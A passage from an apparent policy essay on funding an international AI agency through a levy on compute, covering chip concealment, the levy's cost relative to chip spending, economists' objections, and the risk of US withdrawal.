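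Companies might also hide their computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists on-chip metering among mechanisms not yet good enough for governance, so a levy on chip use would depend heavily on what companies chose to report. Counting the chips a company owns is easier because sellers and customs offices keep records, though these will miss smuggled chips. A company that concealed its chips would raise its competitors' bills, giving them a reason to look for discrepancies.

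Companies spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a $300 million levy would add about an eighth of one percent to their annual cost. Some economists object to any charge on computing. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* argues that it would harm productivity and quotes a Brookings study that compares it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. That objection is reasonable for a tax meant to slow AI down or replace income tax, but it has little force against a levy this small.

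The political objection is harder to answer. The five largest owners of computing power are all American. Their bills and the US government's contribution, if it paid the most a state can, would make up $257 million of the first year's $500 million. The limit on each company's share protects the agency from one company acting alone, but the US government could leave the agency and forbid all five to pay. The agency would then lose just over half its income, and its reserve would cover the loss for less than five months.
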